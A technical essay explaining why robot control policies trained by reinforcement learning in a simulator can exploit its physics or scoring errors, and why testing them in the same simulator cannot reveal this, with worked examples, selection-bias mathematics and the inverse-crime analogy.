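# Why Testing a Learned Policy in Its Own Training Simulator Cannot Expose Simulator Exploits

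## How robot policies are trained and scored in simulation

Many robots learn their skills by trial and error in a computer simulation of the robot, the objects around it and how they physically interact. A learning algorithm tries out behaviour in the simulation and keeps whatever earns a high score. Engineers then usually test the finished controller in the same simulation before copying it onto the real machine. Every simulation has errors, and behaviour that depends on them can score as well in this test as it did in training.

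### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the rule that turns a robot's observations into actions. In current work it is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs motor commands. At each time step the robot acts, the world changes, and scoring code computes a reward, a number that is high when things go as the designer wants. One run from start to finish is called a rollout, or episode. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

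Chance enters every run, through the starting position for instance, so a policy's quality is its average over many rollouts. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, define this expected return in the standard way:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over rollouts. If a successful rollout earns a single undiscounted reward of 1 and a failed rollout earns nothing, J(π) is the success rate.

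Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that raise J(π) through experience. The algorithm starts with a policy that acts more or less at random and collects a batch of rollouts. It then changes the network's parameters to make the actions that went with high returns more likely, and repeats the cycle with the changed policy. Evolutionary methods, common in 1990s robotics, raise J(π) more crudely by keeping a population of controllers, copying the high scorers with random changes, and discarding the low scorers. Both kinds of method use the score to guide the search, regardless of why a rollout scored well.

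### Why the training happens in simulation

A policy that learns by trial and error needs a great many trials. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) point out in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* that experiments on hardware are slow, need experts to run them and wear out expensive equipment. A half-trained policy can also wreck the robot or injure someone nearby. In a simulator, a fall does no damage, thousands of copies of the robot can train at once, and any episode can restart from the same state.

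*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs both physics and learning on one graphics processor. Isaac Gym's developers reported speedups of 100 to 1,000 times over pipelines that simulate on CPUs, and other researchers used it to train walking policies for four-legged robots in minutes.

Results in simulation often carry over to real robots. According to the same monograph, legged robots now routinely walk using policies trained entirely in simulation, though the training usually varies the physics and uses motor models learned from data. Manipulation with grippers or hands is harder because contact, deformation and vision all differ between simulation and reality, so policies for these tasks typically need some real data as well.

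### What a simulator can get wrong

*Physical AI* lists four parts of a simulator: the dynamics, the model of the sensor readings, the starting conditions, and the check that decides whether an episode succeeded. Any of them can differ from reality.

Contact and friction are well-known sources of simulation error. Real materials deform under pressure, and friction changes with sliding speed. Simulators approximate these effects with point contacts, simplified friction laws or small springs, because the full calculation would take too long. MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, treats contact as a soft constraint and lets solid bodies overlap slightly. PhysX, an engine from NVIDIA, pushes overlapping bodies apart within a single time step.

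The second approach can go badly wrong. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined a simulated task in which a robot places a can in a basket. The benchmark's version of PhysX calculated an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the basket wall, although they were not touching, and then removed the overlap in one step. In one episode, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second and the can flew out of the basket. Across five such container tasks, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained this kind of artifact.

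In that case the fault mostly lowered the score, but a soft contact model can raise it. *Physical AI* warns that such a model can let a part slide into a tight opening where the real part would bind.

According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most simulators model a motor as delivering torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command. Real motors lag, have dead zones and play in their gears, and lose torque when the battery voltage drops under load. The manufacturer's firmware also filters their commands in ways that users often cannot inspect.

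Simulated sensors tend to produce cleaner data than real ones. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size, but a real depth camera's noise depends on distance, surface and motion, and shiny objects can leave holes in the image. Some training set-ups skip the sensors altogether. Simulations often supply the exact pose of the object, which no real robot has. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which describes a project on a dexterous robot hand, lists this among its main sources of mismatch between simulation and reality.

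The code that checks whether a policy succeeded is easy to overlook, and it can be wrong. For example, it may count an insertion as successful because the part reached the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audited these checkers in simulated manipulation benchmarks and found both phantom successes and silent failures. It then re-scored published policy runs with repaired checkers and found that the defects had affected the reported success rates.

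None of this makes a simulator useless, because its faults matter only where a policy runs into them. A simulator with a hopeless model of cloth may serve perfectly well for a robot that never touches cloth. For this reason Aljalbout and colleagues separate the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and the real world, from the performance gap, the difference between one policy's scores in the two. They define the performance gap as an absolute value. If one keeps the sign, the same comparison gives the simulator error of a policy:

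e(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

A positive e(π) means the simulated score is too high. The error depends on both the simulator and the policy, so two policies in the same simulator can have very different errors.

### The usual test

After training, engineers commonly score a policy by running it in scenes set by a list of random seeds, as Zhou and colleagues describe for simulated benchmarks. Each seed fixes the details of one scene, such as where the can and the basket stand. An episode ends when a scripted check detects success or the robot reaches its action limit. If S of N episodes succeed, the benchmark score is S/N.

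The evaluation can use seeds that never occurred in training, and a stricter evaluator may also change the objects, lighting or room layout. The physics engine, contact model, simulated motors and sensors, and scoring code usually stay the same. An evaluation that runs the finished policy in its training simulator and judges it by the simulated score is a same-simulator test, even if the scenes are new.

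Such tests are popular because they are inexpensive and anyone can repeat them under identical conditions, which no laboratory can quite do with real robots. They also catch one important kind of failure.

### Three ways to fail on the real robot

A policy that does well in training and badly on the real robot may have overfitted to its training episodes. An overfitted policy has more or less memorised its training scenes, so it reaches for the spot where the cup always stood. Overfitting also affects benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues cite two studies of the LIBERO benchmark in which high scores often fell when objects, layouts and observations changed. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) checks whether models have overfitted to one fixed set of test scenes, and whether they have overfitted to the narrow range those scenes come from. Testing inside the simulator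 reveals both problems, using new seeds to detect memorised scenes and new layouts to detect overfitting to a narrow range.

A policy may instead have learned a sound skill that works less well on a real robot, which is the ordinary sim-to-real gap. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, gives friction as an example. Simulators often underestimate it, so a policy trained in one can send the right motor commands with too little force to get the real robot moving. Retraining with a more accurate friction value may well fix this. A test in the same simulator does not measure the loss, since it includes no real trial, but the policy's score still reflects a real skill.

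A simulator exploit is behaviour whose high simulated score depends on something the simulator gets wrong. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a recent case involving the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Its simulators were world models, neural networks trained on recordings to predict the robot's next state. The recordings contained 10,000 rows of data and no falls. The auditors rebuilt the models and trained policies inside them, where at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. When run in physics, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The models had been accurate on recordings held back from their training, but the failed policies reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original authors' policy. In that region, the models' prediction errors favoured the policies.

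The distinction between an ordinary gap and an exploit is not sharp, because a gait tuned to slightly wrong friction also relies on an error. If someone fixed the simulator and ran the same policy again, a sound skill would score somewhat lower, while an exploit would no longer have the mechanism that made it succeed.

### A worry from the 1990s

Roboticists have long distrusted success in simulation. Rodney Brooks wrote in 1992 that it was "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors behave so differently from simulated ones. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey quoted this warning in *Noise and The Reality Gap* and tested it experimentally.

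Researchers built a simulation of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, from measurements of its motors and sensors. They evolved small neural networks in the simulation for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. They ran the evolution five times for each task at each of three noise levels, for thirty runs in all: no noise, the amount they had measured on the robot, and double that. Then they loaded the networks onto the Khepera and scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

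| Noise in the simulation | Match, obstacle avoidance | Match, light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These are averages of subjective marks for five controllers each, so they are rough. Still, Brooks's near certainty did not hold for this robot. Behaviour carried over well when the simulation had realistic noise, and the judges saw no difference between what one light seeker did in simulation and in reality. The authors cautioned that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots.

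One controller, evolved in simulation without noise, scored well by circling the arena forever, turning exactly ninety degrees each time. A real Khepera robot never responds exactly the same way twice, so its turns were slightly off, and because the network was blind on one side, the robot ran into things. Another controller, evolved with double noise, steered by two light sensors that were both only just lit when the robot faced the lamp. In the simulator, the excess noise sometimes raised both readings at once, which drove the robot forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

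Jakobi and colleagues also tested each controller repeatedly in simulation and rated its quality there. That light seeker got 7 out of 10, the second-best mark in its group of five, but its match with reality got 2, the lowest of all thirty. They concluded that the wrong noise level opens up whole classes of behaviour that score highly in simulation and "necessarily fail to work in reality". This problem goes beyond the simulator inaccuracy that Brooks had worried about, because the search had settled on behaviour that needed the inaccuracy to work.

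Jakobi argued in 1997 that controllers that stay reliable under enough simulated noise would transfer to real robots, however crude the simulation. This idea is an ancestor of today's domain randomization, which trains a policy across many versions of a simulator with varied masses, friction and delays. In 2010 Koos and colleagues proposed that the best solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator models badly. Muratore and colleagues in 2019 applied the name "simulation optimization bias" to the systematic overestimate that comes from picking a policy for its score in an imperfect simulation. By 2025 the problem was well known, and Aljalbout and colleagues write in their introduction that policies can do very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies".

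### The parcel arm

In an invented example, a warehouse arm has to put parcels into the compartments of a steel shelf, many of them barely wider than the parcel. Its engineers train it in a simulator with soft contact, and the scoring code counts a success when the parcel sits at the right depth. The policy learns to press each parcel hard against the side of the compartment, at a slight angle. The simulator then lets the cardboard and steel overlap by a few millimetres with little resistance, so the parcel slides in. The arm places 95% of its parcels in the simulator. On the real shelf, the steel does not give way, parcels jam or buckle in the tight compartments, and the arm places 60%. The policy's simulator error is e(π) = 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

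Suppose a second policy for the same arm squares each parcel up with the opening before pushing it. This policy also places 95% in simulation, and it does about as well on the real shelf. An engineer who logged how deeply the simulated bodies overlap could probably pick out the first policy, but the usual test reports only the success rate, which is 95% for both and so doesn't distinguish the first policy from the skilled one.

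## How policy optimization searches out the simulator's errors

Rearranging the definition of simulator error gives the quantity that training in a simulator maximizes:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

The learning algorithm receives only the left-hand side. A policy can raise it by doing the real task better or by moving towards behaviour that the simulator overrates, and the algorithm treats equal gains from either source the same.

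### Two terms in one score

Most reinforcement learning for robots changes the policy in small steps that follow the gradient, written ∇, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

∇J_sim = ∇J_real + ∇e

Suppose that, early in the parcel arm's training, pressing a little harder against the side of the compartment lowers the real success rate by one percentage point and raises the simulator's error by three. The simulated success rate goes up by two points, so the update makes the arm press harder, and the next update starts from there. *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies such conflicts on a toy problem by comparing the gradient from an inaccurate model with the true one, and stresses that the sign matters most. A step with the wrong sign makes the policy worse, but one with only the wrong length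 still improves it.

Simulator error can mislead the search only if it differs between policies. If a simulator overrates every policy by 0.2, the error's gradient ∇e is zero everywhere, so training still finds the right policy, though its simulated score is 0.2 too high.

The decomposition also yields an exact result that involves no gradients and no probability. Let π_s be the policy that training picks and π_r the policy that is best in reality, and suppose that π_s scores at least as well as π_r in the simulator. Writing both simulated scores as sums and moving the terms around gives

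e(π_s) − e(π_r) ≥ J_real(π_r) − J_real(π_s) ≥ 0

So the chosen policy's error is at least as large as the truly best policy's, and the difference is at least the real performance lost by the choice. If the parcel arm loses 35 points of real success because its engineers chose the pressing policy over the one that squares parcels up, the simulator's error for the pressing policy must be at least 35 points higher than its error for the other. Even so, e(π_s) need not be positive, since a simulator may underrate both policies.

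### An opponent without intent

Researchers call policy optimization adversarial because the search tends to end up at policies that exploit the simulator's errors. The learning algorithm is not designed to deceive anyone, and it has no representation of the real world that the simulator is supposed to match.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe a game between two players. One chooses a simulator M̂ and wants it to match the real world M. The other chooses a policy and wants the policy's expected return V in the simulator to differ from its return in reality as much as possible:

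min over M̂, max over π, of | V_π(M) − V_π(M̂) |

Unlike the opponent in the game, ordinary training maximizes only V_π(M̂), which is J_sim, so it steers away from errors that make the simulated score too low, whereas the opponent would exploit errors in either direction. But among policies that perform equally well in reality, the one with the highest simulated score also has the largest favourable error. When choosing among such policies, training therefore does what an opponent looking for the largest favourable error would do.

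The parcel arm's task has such flat regions. Early in training, a parcel jams on the real shelf whether it is five degrees off or four, so small improvements in alignment earn nothing there. Squaring the parcel up properly takes a good estimate of its pose and several well-timed corrections, which the policy has to learn together. Pressing harder takes only a slightly larger motor command. If the soft contact model rewards every bit of extra pressure, the search can steadily increase its reward by pressing harder, but it gets little guidance toward squaring the parcel up.

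Dann and colleagues also prove that finding the worst-case policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with a measure of the simulator's one-step error as the reward. The methods that find a walking gait can therefore also find a simulator's worst faults. High average accuracy gives little protection because it is measured over the states in the test data, while a policy affects which states it visits. A simulator could predict 99% of transitions correctly and still be wrong about one that a policy learns to use repeatedly.

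*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* reports a similar result for the ANYmal robot. The audit fine-tuned 18 copies of the original researchers' released world model on data from a physics engine. All 18 predicted that engine's motion better than the released model did, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed. The test physics was a hand-built MuJoCo model and no real robot was involved, so the result concerns a mismatch between two simulations. It still shows that better prediction on test data need not make a simulator safer to optimize against.

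The audit also describes a weakness in how the released system handles falls. A separate network predicts when an episode should end, and it learns only from recorded states, none of which shows a fall. During policy training, this network's predictions alone determine what counts as a fall. A policy that reaches unfamiliar postures may therefore collect reward for steps that the real robot would spend on the ground.

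*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), about a swimming robot fish, says that "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". Its simulator used a fluid model that needed little computation, with coefficients fitted to moderate swimming motions, and left out effects such as vortex shedding. A policy that commanded the motor directly settled on a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The authors say that the general lesson is one interpretation of their results and that their experiments don't prove it. They never ran an unconstrained policy on the fish.

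### How much error the winner carries

Selecting the policy with the highest simulated score can produce a large error even when the simulator's errors average zero across policies. Suppose an engineer has a pool of candidate policies whose real quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The simulator's error is independent of quality and is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The engineer knows each policy's simulated score exactly, without noise from lucky episodes, and keeps the candidate with the highest score.

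The simulated score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 1, so its standard deviation is √2. The largest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest simulated score among 10 candidates averages about 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.2 above the mean. Because quality and error have the same spread, on average half of that, about 1.1 units, is error.

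For larger pools, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a handy formula for the average maximum of n standard normal draws:

m_n ≈ (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴

With 1,000 candidates, m_n is about 3.24, so the winner's error is 3.24/√2 ≈ 2.3 units, although errors across the pool average zero.

The winner is also 2.3 units better than average in reality. Searching harder has paid off, and the engineer's mistake would be to believe the whole 4.6. More generally, if real quality has standard deviation σ_r and error has standard deviation σ_e, the winner's expected error is

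m_n σ_e² / √(σ_r² + σ_e²)

If all the candidates are equally good, σ_r is zero and the winner's lead is all error. If quality varies three times as much as error, the lead of the best of 1,000 consists of about 1.0 unit of error and 9.2 units of real quality.

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large, but errors caused by software faults can be. Suppose one policy in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds 10 units to its simulated score. Averaged over all policies, the bug contributes an error of only 0.001, which no one would notice. An auditor who checks 100 policies at random misses it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, and would need to check about 30,000 policies to have a 95% chance of finding it. A search over 100,000 policies includes at least one that triggers the bug with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%, and the extra 10 units ensure that the search keeps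 such a policy.

If we add this bug to the normal example, searching a hundred times more candidates produces a worse policy with a far higher simulator score. A search over 1,000 candidates usually includes none that trigger the bug, and its winner has a real quality of about 2.3. A search over 100,000 includes around ten that do. One of those ten almost certainly wins, so the final choice is in effect the best of ten, with a real quality of about 1 instead of the 3.1 it would have reached without the bug.

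Real training doesn't draw policies at random. A gradient method follows slopes in the simulated score, so it may miss a bug that only one isolated policy triggers. But it may find a much rarer fault very quickly if the score rises steadily on the way there, as it does for the parcel arm, where each extra bit of pressure raises it a little.

### The optimizer's curse

The same effect occurs whenever people choose the option with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for business decisions. Even if the estimate for every option is right on average, the chosen option will on average prove worse than its estimate, because the choice favours options whose estimates happened to be too high.

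In their illustration, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The effect weakens if the options truly differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, recalculated the expected disappointment for different distances between the true values, after a reader pointed out an error in their simulation model:

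| Distance between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The original paper gave a disappointment of only 0.22 at a distance of 1. The corrected figures fall more slowly as the distance grows, so moderate differences in real quality protect the decision maker less than the original figures implied.

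Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the normal example above, with equal spreads, this means halving each policy's lead over the average. To make the adjustment, an engineer needs some idea of how large the simulator's errors are compared with the differences in real quality, which can't be determined from simulated scores alone.

### Simulation optimization bias

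For a simulator with uncertain parameters, selection has a provable direction. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and ξ for the simulator's, such as masses, friction and delays. J(θ, ξ) is the policy's expected return in one version of the simulator, and J(θ) is its average over the whole distribution of versions. Training can use only a sample of n versions, so it maximizes the sample average instead:

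Ĵ_n(θ) = (1/n) [ J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξ_n) ]

For a policy that someone fixed before drawing the sample, Ĵ_n(θ) is right on average. For a policy that training chose using the sample, it tends to be too high. Muratore and colleagues define the simulation optimization bias as

b_n = E[ max over θ of Ĵ_n(θ) ] − max over θ of J(θ)

Here E is the average over possible samples. The first term is the average best score attainable in training, and the second is the best score any policy can achieve over the full distribution.

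The bias is never negative. For any fixed policy θ′, the maximum of Ĵ_n in every sample is at least Ĵ_n(θ′), since θ′ is one of the policies it ranges over. The expected maximum is therefore at least E[Ĵ_n(θ′)], which equals J(θ′). This holds for every θ′, including the best one, so b_n ≥ 0. The result is a case of Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function and the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The bias is zero only if some policy that is best over the full distribution is also best in practically every sample.

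Suppose the parcel arm's cardboard is slippery or rough with equal probability. A gentle push always works on slippery boxes and never on rough ones, a hard push does the reverse, and a medium push works 60% of the time on both. The medium push is best over the full distribution, at 60%. Training on a single sampled version always finds a policy that scores 100% on that version, so the bias is 0.40. With two sampled versions, half of all samples contain one slippery and one rough version, and the medium push scores best on those, at 60%. The expected best score drops to 80% and the bias to 0.20. With three versions, the bias is 0.15.

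Training can overestimate the chosen policy's score by more than the bias. In the case with one version, the winner scores 100% in training and 50% over the full distribution, a difference of 50 percentage points. The bias accounts for 40 of these points, and the other 10 are the optimality gap, the amount by which the chosen policy falls short of the best one. Muratore and colleagues' SPOTA algorithm estimates this gap to decide when training can stop.

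Operations researchers knew of the bias well before roboticists took it up. Hobbs and Hepenstal proved that in linear programs, where a planner maximizes a weighted sum under linear constraints, errors in estimating the weights make the best result look too good on average. *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Mak, Morton and Wood, 1999) covers problems in which a planner must decide before knowing the outcome of random events. In one test case, a freight company positions its lorries in the morning without knowing the day's shipments. A planner who optimizes for a sample of possible days has what the paper calls "inside information", because the plan only has to work for the days in the sample.

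Mak and colleagues proved that the sampled optimum is optimistic on average and that the expected optimism never grows as the sample gets larger. Their proofs, written for costs rather than rewards, don't require the problem to be smooth or convex, so the argument also applies to neural network policies. Terms vary in the robotics literature. In the 2018 paper *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, Muratore, Treede and colleagues used "simulation optimization bias" for the quantity that the 2019 paper calls the optimality gap.

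The theorem covers less than its name suggests. J(θ) is an average over versions of the simulator, and real performance appears nowhere in the definition. If the training score is Ĵ_n, a policy's simulator error has two parts:

e(π) = [ Ĵ_n(π) − J(π) ] + [ J(π) − J_real(π) ]

The theorem is about the first bracket, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The second bracket contains any mistake in the chosen distribution, as well as structural error, meaning faults in the simulator's equations or code that no parameter setting removes. If the parcel arm's engineers sampled a million friction values, the simulator would still let cardboard sink into steel at every one of them.

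Jensen's inequality does not determine the sign of the second bracket, because the simulator's code is not a random draw that is correct on average. Muratore and colleagues' warning that any optimization method will exploit a simulator's flaws for "virtual" improvement is sensible as a general warning, but it goes further than their theorem. For structural error, the firm result is the inequality between the chosen policy and the truly best one. Beyond that, the outcome depends on how the errors are spread across policies and how thoroughly the search covers those policies.

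### When training does not end in an exploit

Many simulator errors lower the score. When the physics engine flung a can out of its basket, the policy lost score, and further training would tend to make it avoid whatever triggered the fault. Such errors can lead training to discard a sound way of doing the task, but they don't inflate the score of the policy it keeps, which may be accurate or even too low.

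A weak search also finds smaller errors and may miss rare bugs. In the normal example, the winner's error grows slowly, from 1.1 units with 10 candidates to 2.3 with 1,000 and 3.4 with a million. Restricting what a policy can do has a similar effect. The robot fish's designers let the final policy adjust only a handful of gait parameters, so the fluid model had to be right only for the motions those parameters could produce. The resulting controller worked on the real fish without further training.

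*Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a method that plans a short way ahead in a learned model, takes one action, observes the result and plans again. The researchers compared predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a benchmark in which a two-link pendulum must swing itself upright. The differences were quite small over three training seeds with ten test episodes each. The researchers think this is probably because the short horizon leaves errors little time to build up and constant replanning corrects some of them. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task, for which the model was already accurate.

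The real skill is often easier to find than any exploit. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) notes that nearly all modern locomotion research starts in simulation. That practice could hardly have spread if every long search ended in a useless exploit. In terms of the normal example, learning to stay upright makes such a large difference to the real score that small simulator errors can't outweigh it.

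Later in training, once a policy has learned most of the task, ∇J_real is small and the remaining gradient may come mainly from ∇e. How much the simulator can overrate a policy depends partly on the score. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a policy that truly succeeds 95% of the time can be overrated by at most five percentage points. A reward for speed has no such limit, so an error in the friction model could keep raising the score for ever faster gaits.

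Small changes to a simulator can also determine whether it is easier for a policy to learn the task or exploit the simulator's errors. Policies trained in the released ANYmal model walked when the auditor tested them in physics. After the model was fine-tuned for only twenty steps at the original learning rate, policies trained in it no longer walked in that test.

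## Why a test in the same simulator repeats the errors

Suppose the parcel arm's engineers test the pressing policy in its training simulator, using scenes it has never met. They run N episodes, record the return G of each, and take the average:

Ĝ_N = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / N

The simulator's physics and scoring code produce each of these returns, so each has the expected value J_sim(π). Because the returns are independent, the law of large numbers implies that their average, Ĝ_N, converges to J_sim(π) as N grows, regardless of the policy's real performance, J_real(π).

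### More runs, the same wrong number

For a success rate p measured over N runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. In the simulator, the pressing policy's success rate is 95% plus or minus 4.3 percentage points after 100 runs, and 95% plus or minus 0.4 after 10,000. On the real shelf, the policy places 60% of its parcels. The longer test narrows the interval but leaves its center 35 points too high, because both tests estimate the success rate in the simulator.

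The expected squared difference between the test result and the real success rate is

E[(Ĝ_N − J_real)²] = p(1 − p)/N + e(π)²

More runs shrink the sampling term p(1 − p)/N but leave e(π)² at 0.35², or 0.1225. With 100 runs, sampling noise is already less than half a percent of the expected squared error. Two trials on the real shelf would have an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4/2 = 0.12, which is lower than any number of simulated runs can reach, though two trials are too few to certify a robot.

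Testing on newly drawn versions of the simulator removes one source of optimistic bias, since it would expose a policy that suits only the few versions it trained on, but it does not reduce structural error.

### What a pass is worth as evidence

A test result is evidence for an exploit only if exploiting policies produce it more often than skilled ones do. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

odds of an exploit after a pass = odds before × P(pass | exploit) / P(pass | skill)

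The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose one in ten policies that reach the test relies on an exploit and the other nine do not, so the odds of an exploit are 1 to 9. Both kinds earn high simulated scores, which is why training kept them, and suppose both pass the test with probability 0.99. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and a pass leaves the chance of an exploit at 10%. If both kinds are also equally likely to pass nine more rounds, passing those rounds leaves it at 10% too.

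Suppose an independent test passes 95% of skilled policies and 5% of exploiting ones. The likelihood ratio is 1/19, so a pass lowers the odds that the policy is exploiting the simulator to 1 to 171, or a chance of about 0.6%. A failure raises the chance to about 68%. The engineers learn far more from this test than from one in the simulator, even though it wrongly fails more skilled policies.

In practice, some candidates are neither skilled nor exploiting the simulator. Suppose half have memorised their training scenes, 45% are skilled and 5% exploit the simulator. Suppose also that a test with new seeds passes all the skilled and exploiting policies but only a tenth of the memorisers. Among the policies that pass, about 82% are skilled, 9% are memorisers and 9% exploit the simulator. Passing nearly doubles both the chance that a policy is skilled and the chance that it exploits the simulator,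 because the test removes only memorisers.

The likelihood ratio need not be 1. Some exploits are fragile, and if exploiting policies pass a varied test only half the time, a pass lowers the chance of an exploit from 10% to about 5%. But if the pass mark is so high that only 30% of skilled policies reach it while 99% of exploiting ones do, a pass raises the chance to 27%.

### New seeds, new layouts, longer runs and stress tests

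New seeds and layouts expose overfitting, and they may also change how often a policy triggers a simulator fault. On a shelf with wide compartments, the pressing policy may hardly touch the sides, so its simulator error there will be small. In a tight compartment, the contact model again lets cardboard sink into steel, and the scoring code again counts a success.

Longer runs reveal faults that build up. An arm that nudges the shelf by a millimetre with every parcel may place the first ten correctly but miss the opening after two hundred. A longer run doesn't help expose a simulator error that lets parcels slide through soft steel, because they will slide through in the same way however long the run lasts.

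In a simulated stress test, engineers might shove the arm, delay its commands, blank out a camera or load heavier parcels. Policies with no margin for error tend to fail. The test can also expose an exploit if the engineers happen to vary the thing it depends on. The Khepera controller that circled its arena in exact ninety-degree turns needed noise-free motors, so simulated motor noise would probably have upset it. But engineers would first have to know that real motors are noisy, and roughly how noisy, because doubling the noise produced another exploit. Shoves and heavier parcels don't change the contact model that the parcel arm's pressing policy exploits. Because that policy braces the parcel against the side of the compartment, it might even withstand a shove better than the policy that squares the parcel up.

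Tests in the same simulator are still worth running. They catch overfitting, quickly show when a software change has broken something, and rule out hopeless policies before anyone spends time on the real robot. However, a policy can also fail because of a simulator error, as when the physics engine threw the can out of its basket.

Comparing policies takes more care, because the ranking is safe only if their simulator errors are similar or the real difference is much larger.

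### Inspecting the simulated behaviour

Engineers can catch exploits without leaving the simulator by watching a video of the run, plotting the contact forces or checking whether energy appears without a source. A can that leaves its basket at 22 metres per second, for example, looks wrong to anyone. This seems to contradict the claim that a test in the training simulator cannot expose exploits.

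However, a person watching the simulation knows things that the simulator leaves out. An engineer who sees four millimetres of overlap between parcel and shelf in a log can recognise it as an error only by knowing that steel does not give way. Automated checks also depend on outside knowledge, since the programmer who writes an energy monitor takes the conservation of energy from physics. Inspection is therefore a separate test with its own likelihood ratio. If the engineers' inspection clears 95% of skilled policies and 30% of exploiting ones, clearance lowers the chance of an exploit from 10% to about 3.4%. So the argument applies to the simulated score, and engineers have good reason to look at more than the score.

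Engineers can check a policy with very little outside knowledge by halving the simulator's time step and running the policy again. If it then succeeds far less often, it probably depended on a numerical error, because a sound result should barely change when the computer solves the same equations in smaller steps. This check in effect compares two simulators, though, and it cannot reveal errors in the equations themselves.

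Inspection also depends on what people notice, and nobody watches all 10,000 runs. The overlap may happen deep inside the compartment, out of the camera's view, and a gait tuned to slightly wrong friction looks like any other gait.

### The inverse crime

Researchers in other fields found and named the same fault decades ago while working on inverse problems. Solving an inverse problem means finding the cause of a set of measurements, such as working out an object's shape from the sound waves it scatters. This requires a forward model, which calculates the measurements a given object would produce. The method looks for an object whose calculated measurements match the real ones. To test a method, researchers often invent an object, calculate its measurements and check whether the method recovers the object.

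According to Wirgin's *The inverse crime*, David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term "inverse crime" in their 1992 textbook on scattering. It means using the same model to generate the test data and to invert them. Their rule was that the data should come from a forward solver with "no connection to the inverse solver".

Some algebra in Wirgin's paper, with invented numbers, shows how the inverse crime hides an error. Suppose the true measurement of a quantity φ is d = φ + 0.2φ², but the method uses d = φ. If φ is 0.5, the real measurement is 0.55, so the method's answer is 10% too high. If a tester instead generates the data with the method's own formula, d is 0.5 and the method recovers φ exactly, so the test shows no error.

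Wirgin argues the opposite, that anyone who wants an accurate answer should not choose an unconnected model, because the mismatch causes the 10% error. But if reality follows the longer formula, the method will make that error on real data, and the test should show it.

His other objection is stronger. A same-model test can reveal that a problem has several answers. If one tries to locate a mirror from a single reflected wave, positions that differ by any whole number of half-wavelengths fit equally well, so the method can't tell them apart even with a perfect model. The same analysis also points to measuring again at another frequency as a remedy.

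Researchers sometimes commit an inverse crime on purpose, meaning they test a method on data generated by the same model the method uses. *Few-view single photon emission computed tomography (SPECT) reconstruction* (2012), a medical imaging study, did this to check that its technique works when the models are known exactly. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods that image the body with electric currents, describes a same-model test as a natural first step and a failure as a way to diagnose the program. For later tests, it recommends an independent forward model. At the very least, researchers should generate the data on a much finer computational mesh that does not simply subdivide the one the method uses.

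A new mesh only changes how the computer solves the equations. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) warns that the inverse crime produces overconfident solutions and exaggerated resolution. It asks for differences in the noise, in how the surface scatters light and in how the model represents the surface. *AdjointFlow* (2026) describes a more limited precaution, which was to train a learned method on data from one numerical scheme and test it on data from less accurate versions. This changed the simulated measurements by up to 10%. The test checks whether the method tolerates numerical differences, but not whether it tolerates mistaken physics.

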